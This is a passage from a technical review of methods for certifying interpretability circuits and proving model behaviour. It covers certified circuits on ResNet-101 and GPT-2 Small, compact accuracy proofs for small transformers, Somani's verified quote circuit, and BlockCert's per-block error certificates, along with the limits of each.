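r = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del )

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The same formula applies to components certified as excluded from the circuit, with μ as the probability that the search omits them.

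For their main image experiments, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The formula gives log(0.55) / log(0.6) = 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. One edit can lower a selection probability of 0.95 to 0.95 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.55, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 0.95 − 1 + 0.36 = 0.31.

A larger radius requires deleting more examples, which leaves the search with less data. The table gives the lowest deletion probability that reaches each radius when τ is 0.95, and the average number of examples left in each run.

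| Edits covered | Lowest p_del | Left of 50 examples | Left of 100 | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 22.5 | 45 | 450 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 5.6 | 11 | 113 |
| 11 | 0.947 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 59 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

At high deletion rates, the radius is about 0.6 times the dataset size divided by the average number of examples left. A search that needs ten examples per run can therefore be certified against changes to about 6% of the dataset, however large the dataset is. This constraint matters less for program files, because a file of 100,000 bytes still has 500 left after 99.5% are deleted, whereas discovery sets usually have only tens or hundreds of examples to begin with.

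### What the proof supports

Anani and colleagues state that every certified decision stays the same on any dataset within r edits. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that a majority of runs would still agree with the decision. It does not show that the agreement would stay above τ.

Suppose τ is 0.95, p_del is 0.6, and the search selects a component with probability 0.99. Replacing one example could lower this probability to 0.59. Most runs would still select the component, but the method would abstain and leave it out of the circuit, so a single edit can change the certified circuit. To rule this out, p_del would have to be above 0.95, even for a component that every run selects.

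The proof does guarantee that no component can switch between certified in and certified out within r edits. It also guarantees that every component of the certified circuit stays in the majority-vote circuit, which contains the components that more than half of the runs would select. Fischer and colleagues' theorem has the same gap, since its radius is the distance at which a pixel's label could lose its majority.

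The certificate is also statistical, because 1,000 runs only estimate the selection probabilities. Anani and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error. In an early version of the paper, from February 2026, this chance applied to each component separately, and they mentioned an optional correction to cover all components at once. The network in their main experiments has 3,840 components, so the stated confidence would have allowed up to about four wrong decisions per circuit.

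The final version includes the correction, which divides the allowed 0.1% chance of error by the number of components so that the 99.9% confidence applies to all the decisions in a circuit together. This raises the bar for certification only slightly. With τ at 0.95, the minimum number of runs that must agree to certify a component rises from 971 of 1,000 to 982. The 99.9% still applies to one circuit at a time, so if a researcher certifies circuits for 100 classes, the chance of an error in at least one of them could be as high as 10%.

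Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds. Two circuits found for the same class with different seeds shared 97.3% of their combined components on average, and more than 95% even for the ten least stable classes. The seeds changed only which examples each run deleted from the same dataset. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a precise estimate, but not that a new set of images would give the same circuit.

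### A stable circuit can be wrong

The certificate limits how much the choice of components depends on the dataset, but it does not limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the full model's, even on inputs in the discovery set. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues do limit that difference, but only near a few images.

If a search ignores its data and returns the same ten components on every run, its decisions can be certified for any radius, but those components may behave nothing like the full model.

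The earlier example of a side path with a rare trigger shows how this can happen with an ordinary search. If no prompt in the discovery set has the trigger, the search cuts the side path in every run, and the method certifies its exclusion. Adding one prompt with the trigger cannot change that exclusion, because with p_del = 0.6, 60% of the runs delete the prompt and still cut the path. The certificate is therefore valid even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt with the trigger.

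The method can also certify a component that does not belong to the concept. If all 50 photographs of a dog breed were taken on grass, every subset of them also shows grass, so a component that responds to grass may be certified as part of the circuit. The theorem therefore does not support the early version's claim that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept". The method can rule out components that depend on one or two unusual examples, but not those that depend on something all the examples share.

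### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether certified circuits work better on new inputs. Anani and colleagues ran their main tests on ResNet-101, an image classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The components were the 3,840 channels (pattern detectors) at the outputs of the network's four main stages.

The experiments used 100 randomly chosen classes, with 50 images of each as the discovery set. With p_del = 0.6, each run had about 20 images. The baseline search scored every channel by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the prediction, and kept the top-scoring fraction in each stage. Each circuit was tested by setting all other channels to zero and measuring how often the network correctly classified images of that circuit's class.

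They tested the circuits on the 50 discovery images per class and on four sets of shifted images:

- ImageNet-C: ImageNet photographs with added blur.
- OOD-CV: objects in unusual settings, poses and weather, for only six classes.
- ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers.
- ImageNet-O: photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the last two sets in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). For ImageNet-A, they downloaded images of ImageNet classes and deleted every one that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, classified correctly. The full model's 7% accuracy on this set is therefore low by design, although people classify about 90% of the images correctly.

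The table gives the accuracy of each network, with the share of channels that the circuit keeps in brackets.

| Test images | Full model | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit | Smallest possible share of images where certified circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) | 17% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) | 35% |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) | 73% |
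| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 (70%) | 0.98 (42%) | 17% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate on all five sets. *Certified Circuits* reports up to 56% higher accuracy, a relative increase from 0.60 to 0.94, in the abstract of its final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML. The early version reported up to 91% higher accuracy.

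Some of the improvement comes from the choice of circuit size. For each set of test images, Anani and colleagues report the size with the highest accuracy on those same images. A researcher who chose the size before seeing the shifted images would probably do worse. The baseline circuits had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fairer than the absolute numbers. The ImageNet row measures accuracy on the images used to find the circuits, so it does not show their accuracy on new photographs from the same source.

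How much certification improves accuracy also depends on the network and on how the search scores channels. When Anani and colleagues scored channels by average activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.20 to 0.36. When they used a score based on the channels' ranks for each image, it rose from 0.24 to 0.28. In a vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to images, the best certified and baseline circuits were within about two percentage points of each other.

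The threshold improves circuits beyond what the repeated runs achieve alone. Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with majority-vote circuits from the same 1,000 runs. The majority-vote circuits were better than the baseline, and the certified circuits were clearly better than the majority-vote circuits. Anani and colleagues conclude that the components with split votes are mostly spurious and lower accuracy.

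### Higher accuracy than the model means a mismatch

A circuit should reproduce the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes. But a circuit's accuracy score also rises when it gives the right class and the full model does not. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right on 94% of the images and the full model on 7%. The circuits must therefore be right where the model is wrong on at least 87% of the images, so the two can agree on at most 13%. The last column of the table gives this minimum disagreement for each set.

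The baseline circuits can be closer to the model than the certified circuits. On ImageNet, their accuracy is 5 percentage points above the model's, compared with 17 for the certified circuits, and on ImageNet-A the difference is 53 points compared with 87. Either kind of circuit may disagree with the model more than these differences show, but the results give no evidence that certification makes a circuit more faithful.

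High accuracy on one class does not show that a circuit recognises that class. Each circuit was tested on images of its own class, so a network that answered "dog" for every image would score 100% as a dog circuit. Removing channels that provide evidence for other classes would make a circuit answer with its own class more often, which would raise its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. The results are consistent with this, since the certified circuits score between 0.92 and 0.98 on all five sets, while the full model scores between 0.07 and 0.81.

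Further evidence comes from ImageNet-O, whose images belong to no ImageNet class, so no answer is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that ResNet-50 confidently put into one of the classes, and "accuracy" here presumably means predicting that wrong class. The certified circuits predicted it for 98% of the images, compared with 81% for the full model. The images were chosen because a similar network mistook them for the class, so the result does not show how the circuits respond to ordinary images of other classes.

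The early version includes a test on images of other classes, which the final version leaves out. On ImageNet, the full model classified 83% of these images correctly, the baseline circuits 67% and the certified circuits 1%. Anani and colleagues take the 1% as a sign that the certified circuits contain only what is specific to their own class. But a circuit that always answers with its own class would also score close to zero on other classes. To separate the two explanations, they would need to report how often, for example, a dog circuit labels other images as dogs.

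### Fifty-nine edits to a hundred prompts

Anani and colleagues also applied the method to edges in GPT-2 Small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits. The tasks were indirect object identification, a harder version of it with longer prompts, and a version of greater-than in which the answer is the next year. For each task, they used 100 prompts to find the circuits, 100 held-out prompts, and 100 shifted prompts with distracting text. In one shifted prompt, Jennifer talks about a snack while Nicholas looks around the school, and Nicholas later gives a snack to someone.

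On the standard indirect object task and on greater-than, both the certified and the EAP-IG circuits were 100% accurate on held-out and shifted prompts, but the certified circuits used only a tenth to a half as many edges. On the shifted prompts of the harder task, the best certified circuit was right on 91% and the best EAP-IG circuit on 85%, a difference of six prompts out of 100. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the one that did best on the test prompts, and this selection favours the certified circuits.

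As in the image experiments, accuracy does not measure how closely a circuit matches the model. For example, the hand-made indirect object circuit was almost always right on Nainani and colleagues' reworded prompts, but it was much more confident than the model.

The certificates for GPT-2 Small cover up to 59 edits, so more than half of the 100 prompts could change. Covering that many edits requires deleting each prompt with probability p_del = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average. About 37% of runs (0.99^100) keep no prompts.

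With τ at 0.95, an edge is certified in only if at least 95% of the runs select it, so nearly all of the empty runs must select it. An empty run has no information about the task, so if the search always returns the same edges without data, it returns them for both indirect object and greater-than prompts. An edge certified in for one task would then be selected in at least 37% of the runs for the other task, and could never be certified out for that task. The certificate would hold partly because the search often ran without data. If the software draws a new subset whenever one is empty, the deletions no longer follow the distribution that the theorem assumes, so the proof does not apply as it stands.

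Larger discovery sets largely remove this problem. On ResNet-101 with 50 images per class, a radius of 11 or 59 clearly lowered the circuits' accuracy. With 1,000 images per class, each run at a radius of 59 keeps ten images on average and almost never ends up with none. The certified circuits were then more accurate than the baseline on all five sets of test images. But 59 edits amount to only 6% of a 1,000-image dataset. The resampling that changed so many edges in the study by Méloux and colleagues leaves out about 37% of the examples, and a fresh sample from the same source would replace nearly all the examples.

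## Can a match be proved for whole domains or whole transformers?

Researchers have proved statements about every possible input to very small transformers. For full-size transformers, the guarantees so far cover only a fixed list of prompts. Hadad and colleagues' certificates cover tiny balls around a few images, and Anani and colleagues' certificates concern which components a search selects, not how closely the circuit matches the model. Three other approaches are meant to cover a complete set of inputs or a complete transformer, but none has covered both.

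### An accuracy proof for 16.8 million inputs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model's mechanism can replace testing it on every input. In their task, Max-of-4, the model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting points, each with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

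The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, a number b such that the model is right on at least a share b of the inputs. The proof first shows that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, and then runs that calculation on one model. The bound therefore holds even if the idea about the mechanism is wrong, though it may then be low.

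The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Shorter proofs use what the attention head does. The head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies the numbers it attends to, weighted by attention, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

For transformers of this type, Gross and colleagues prove that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). For example, the model must be right on the sequence [5, 31, 20, 12] if it is right on every simpler sequence built from those numbers, such as [5, 31, 5, 12] and [20, 31, 20, 12]. This leaves about 89,000 combinations of largest, last and third number to check. Even shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the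 most harmful member of the group is present.

| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 0.9992 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than checking every input and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Grouping the smaller numbers reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The last proof saves almost no further computation because it still requires multiplying out the matrices that determine what the head copies.

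These bounds concern the full model's accuracy, not a circuit's match to the model, but the method, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, is closely related to work on circuits. The proof gives the unexplained parts the values that would hurt the model's performance most, instead of zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. If the explained parts still produce the right answer, they do so under every ablation within the allowed values. The result therefore does not depend on the researcher's choice of replacement, which changed many of the scores discussed earlier.

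### What the proof adds to a random sample

Random sampling gives a better estimate of average accuracy than the proof does, with almost no work. If a model gets 999 out of 1,000 random inputs right, its accuracy is above 96% with 95% confidence, which is higher than the proved 95.3%. The proof also leaves about 787,000 inputs undecided in the average model, although that model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

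The proof is more useful than a random sample when the input distribution changes. It splits the inputs into groups and bounds the performance on each, so Gross and colleagues can recompute the bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. A random sample doesn't allow this, because inputs that were rare may become common under the new distribution. The recomputed bound may still be poor, and it falls to zero if the new distribution produces only undecided inputs.

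The method also works when there are far too many inputs to test. With 20 numbers instead of four, checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at about 2⁷⁰ times the number used to train GPT-3. Their check of simpler sequences took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

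The guarantee covers every sequence of the stated length with numbers in the stated range, but not longer sequences or larger numbers. A reader has to trust the code that runs the calculation and the general argument, parts of which the paper only sketches. The argument uses real numbers, but the computer rounds them, and Gross and colleagues left closing that gap to future work. The largest models had one layer, a vocabulary of 128 numbers and about 12,600 weights.

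### Why small unexplained errors add up

The shortest proofs give weak bounds because they have to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way. In these models, the attention score between the last number and another number is an entry in a product of four matrices. Almost all of the product follows a simple pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the other number. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left four matrices that look like noise.

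Multiplying these four leftovers together shows that, in the model studied most closely, they change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the leftovers are harmless. But multiplying them out takes work that the shortest proofs are meant to avoid, and the alternative is to bound each leftover separately and combine the bounds.

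| How the proof bounds the leftovers | Largest possible change in the difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method without multiplying out all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Fastest version of the best method | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

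In the third row, the four matrices can stretch a vector by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to roughly 30, or 43 when converted into a difference between two scores. This is too high because the calculation assumes that each matrix's output points in exactly the direction the next one stretches most, which hardly happens with noise. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the whole range of numbers from 0 to 63, so the proof establishes nothing.

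Looser error bounds lower the proved accuracy. When Gross and colleagues switched from the best of these methods to its fastest version, the proved accuracy for this model fell from 0.635 to 0.293. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't reinforce each other, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case.

The same difficulty would affect a proof about a circuit in a larger model. Many of the excluded components have small effects that may largely cancel, but a proof that treats these components as unknown noise has to add up the sizes of their effects. Each further layer also adds more matrices to the product.

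### Using a proof to compare explanations

If a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound, the bound can serve as a score for the explanation. The evidence for this link from Max-of-4 is suggestive but not strong. Some proofs approximate all the attention scores by one simple pattern. In the clearest case, differences in how closely models followed this pattern explained 41% of the variation in their bounds.

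Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to networks for which two earlier studies had proposed different algorithms. One of the tasks was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. The networks had one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier studies had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof:

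1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on how far the idealised network puts the right answer ahead of every wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input as proved if the lead is too large for that difference to reverse.

Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 above the next highest in the idealised network, and each real logit is within 2 of its idealised value. The right answer's logit must then be at least 1 above every other logit in the real network. The third step proves that a simplified model matches the real one to within a stated distance on each input, which is the kind of statement a circuit claim needs.

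The proofs ran three times faster than testing every input, but they showed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, so the method can help to choose between explanations of the same network.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. An earlier study described the MLP in such networks by trying every input, which becomes infeasible for larger problems and doesn't simplify anything. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2024 paper bounds the error in linear time by showing that the MLP approximates an integral. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a mechanism by its accuracy and simplicity, but the proofs described here all concern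 one-layer networks.

### Circuits that passed on one set and missed on the next

A proof is possible for a larger transformer if the claim covers a short list of prompts and the researcher can change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, by the independent researcher Neel Somani, does this for a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Its tasks include closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double, and closing a bracket with the right type.

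Somani first tried to find circuits in the usual way. Each time a circuit made an error on new prompts, Somani added those prompts to the discovery set and searched again.

| Prompts available for the search | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit made no errors, but it contained all 144 attention heads, so it explained very little. The last quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt. These results illustrate how hard it is to get from near-perfect to exact agreement. They are also better evidence than most published scores, because the circuits were chosen without using the fresh prompts.

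### A three-edge circuit checked on 1,280 prompts

Somani then dropped the claim about fresh prompts and defined the whole domain as the 768 old and 512 new prompts. Half of these 1,280 prompts need a single quotation mark and the other half need a double one. There is no held-out set, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* makes no claim about other prompts.

The model also had to change, because exact reasoning about an ordinary transformer of this size was intractable. Somani replaced the softmax function and the MLPs' activation function with versions made of straight-line pieces, trained the model, and then removed the normalisation steps, which rescale activations, in a further stage of training. The final model's loss on ordinary text was 3.21, compared with 3.13 for a standard model trained in the same way.

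Next, Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads from the quote circuit with short programs. Each program chooses which earlier tokens to read from by their identity and position. Somani then retrained only the weights these two heads use to read and write information. With both heads switched off, the model is therefore exactly the same before and after retraining, so retraining cannot have created a route to the right answer that bypasses them.

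A final search found that one of the two heads was unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three edges, running from the input to the MLP in the first layer, from there to the other program-controlled head, and from that head to the output. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* proves four properties of it:

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit picks the same quotation mark as a short reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
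| Invariance | Changing irrelevant content does not change the choice | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | Zeroing any one edge changes the choice on at least one prompt | 640 such prompts for each edge |
| Robustness | The choice survives a change of up to 0.01 in every entry of the final residual stream | All prompts |

Running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to check the choices themselves, as Somani acknowledges. Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many perturbations. It has a simple formula here, because without normalisation each logit depends linearly on the final residual stream. Let m be the lead of the chosen mark over the other, and let S be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that produce the two logits. Changing every entry by at most ε lowers the lead by at most ε · S, so the choice is safe whenever

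ε < m / S

With a lead of 3 and S = 200, no change smaller than 0.015 can alter the choice. The smallest limit Somani found on any prompt was 0.0151. These changes apply to the last internal state, so they don't correspond to rewordings of a prompt.

Checking all four properties with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding of the whole circuit took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

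### What the quote certificate leaves out

The equivalence proof compares the circuit with a reference program, not with the full model. The full modified model also chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, so the circuit and the model make the same choices on those prompts. But the proof covers only the choice between the two marks, so it does not bound the KL divergence.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* lists what it does not claim:

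- that the original model's attention follows the program
- that the unmodified model contains a three-edge circuit
- that the circuit is right outside the 1,280 prompts
- that a similar proof exists for brackets at this scale
- that the circuit is equivalent over the full vocabulary
- that the language model as a whole is verified

The solver found a synthetic input outside the list of prompts, at most three tokens long, for which the equivalence fails.

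The model also has other ways to do the task. Before Somani installed any programs, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both selected heads zeroed. The certified path can do the task by itself, but the model may not depend on it. A researcher who used the circuit to predict the effect of damaging this head would usually be wrong.

To accept the certificate, a reader has to trust the code that exports the circuit and does the exact arithmetic. The exported circuit's logits agreed with the running model's to within about 0.00000001, but this agreement was measured rather than proved. Somani came closer to a direct proof on a small model with about 8,000 weights, verifying the same four properties over 128 inputs for each of two tasks without replacing attention heads with programs. However, that model also had a specially designed architecture.

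### When agreement on a dataset is not equivalence

Somani also tested a method that leaves the circuit unchanged. It checks whether a short program describes what the circuit does. The circuits came from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and the method has three steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to copy the circuit's choices over a limited set of abstract inputs.
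2. Search a restricted family of programs for one that agrees with the circuit on a dataset.
3. Use a solver to look for any input in the limited set on which the program and the surrogate disagree.

The search proposed one program for tracking quotation marks and one for counting brackets, and both agreed with the circuit on 100% of the dataset. The solver then proved the bracket program equivalent to the surrogate over the whole limited set, but it refuted the quote program with the input `!"!`. On that input, the program chose a double quotation mark, whereas the circuit and the surrogate chose a single one.

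The program's answer seems sensible, since the only mark in the input is a double one, but the disagreement still shows that the program does not describe the circuit accurately. Checking agreement on the dataset missed the error because the dataset did not include this case.

A proof about the surrogate applies to the circuit only on inputs where the two agree. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* therefore requires comparing them on every input in the same limited set. The refutation also applies only to the family of programs that Somani searched, so a program outside that family might still describe the quote circuit correctly.

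### Recording each block of a transformer

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers much larger models but guarantees much less about them. The method divides a transformer into its layers, called blocks, and builds a replacement for each one. It runs the original model on a few prompts, records each block's inputs and outputs, and runs each replacement on the recorded inputs.

The certificate for a block is a file that states the following for the recorded prompts:

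- Error: the distance between the replacement's output and the original's at each token, as a maximum and a mean.
- Activation coverage: the share of tokens where this distance is small, for example at most 0.01.
- Path coverage: the share of tokens where discrete settings, such as which tokens the attention may read, agree exactly.
- Loss coverage: the share of the model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes when the replacement takes over.
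- Hashes: digital fingerprints of the files, which reveal any later change to them.

In most experiments, a block counts as certified if its activation coverage is at least 94% and its loss coverage is at least 90%. Anyone with the files can recompute these numbers by running a program, so the measurement is reproducible. But a block can pass with large errors on 6% of the tokens.

The replacements also aren't circuits in the usual sense, because Andric copied the original weights into a new format and removed nothing. The errors therefore come only from numerical differences between two implementations of the same calculation. The experiments test whether the copying and checking work, but give no evidence about how well a smaller circuit would match the model.

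The copying mostly worked. In GPT-2 Small, the certified blocks had a mean error of about 0.0000002 on two prompts. In TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, Andric extracted all 22 blocks, and the worst had a mean activation coverage of about 94.5%. A TinyLlama assembled entirely from copied blocks had almost exactly the same average loss as the original on ten varied prompts totaling 251 tokens. In the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights, Andric extracted only three blocks.

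### How block errors combine

The certificates describe blocks one at a time, so Andric also proves a rule for combining their errors. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a block can enlarge the distance between two inputs. Let ε be the error that a replacement adds and L the Lipschitz constant. If the two models' activations are a distance e apart before a block, the distance after it is at most

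L · e + ε

The block can enlarge the existing distance by a factor of L, and its own error comes on top. Applying this to every block in turn gives the bound for the whole model:

final distance ≤ sum over all blocks i of εᵢ · (product of L for all later blocks)

Andric checked the proof in Lean 4, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

In a model with 12 blocks, like GPT-2 Small, an error of 0.01 in each block adds up to at most 0.12 if L is 1. If L is 1.5, the distance is at most 0.01 after the first block, 1.5 · 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.025 after the second and 0.0475 after the third. After the twelfth, it is at most 0.01 · (1.5¹² − 1) / 0.5, or about 2.6. The table adds a case with L = 2 and a model with 22 blocks, like TinyLlama.

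| Lipschitz constant of every block | Bound after 12 blocks | Bound after 22 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 150 |
| 2 | 41 | 42,000 |

Two measurements in *BlockCert* suggest that a constant of 1 is too optimistic. Andric lists the maximum errors of five TinyLlama blocks, and the largest is 0.041. If all 22 blocks had that error and a constant of 1, the total error could not exceed 0.90, but the largest distance observed after replacing blocks was 2.13. Either some other block has a much larger error, or the blocks enlarge errors.

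In the other measurement, Andric reduced the output of the MLP in block 15 to about a third. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42. That is a tenfold increase over the six blocks that follow block 15, or an average factor of about 1.5 per block. These figures cover only the tested prompts, and the worst case may be larger.

The constants that Andric could derive are too large to give a useful combined bound. For the five listed blocks, they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the 21 blocks after the first all had a constant of 100,000, the bound would allow the first block's error of 0.002 alone to grow to about 2 · 10¹⁰². As in the Max-of-4 proofs, the calculation assumes that the error entering each block lies in the direction that the block enlarges most.

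### What the combined bound says about a new prompt

The rule assumes that each block's error stays below ε for every possible input, but the certificates measure the error only on the recorded prompts. No ε is available for other prompts, so the rule gives no bound for them. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as evidence about the recorded data only.

The measured errors are sufficient for the recorded prompts, because the proof uses a block's error only at the activations the original model produces on the prompt in question, and those activations were recorded. But on these prompts anyone can run both models and measure the final distance directly, so the rule adds little. The measured errors don't justify applying the rule to new prompts, where a bound would be most useful.

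The errors changed little on new prompts. Andric recorded certificates on four short prompts, then remeasured the errors of five blocks on the ten varied ones. The mean error in block 15 went from 0.027 to 0.024, and the other blocks also stayed above the required coverage. Stable errors are to be expected because the replacements contain all the original weights.

A smaller replacement might behave very differently. If it omitted a side path like the one in the earlier trigger example, and no recorded prompt contained the trigger, the block would still pass with full coverage.

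The combination rule would give a guarantee for new prompts if someone proved a bound on each block's error over a whole region of inputs, for example with a verifier. That region would have to contain every activation the original model could produce on the prompts of interest, and the Lipschitz constants would have to be far smaller than those found so far. Andric certified constants for the MLPs of five TinyLlama blocks within balls of radius 1, but they were between about 1,000 and 2,000.
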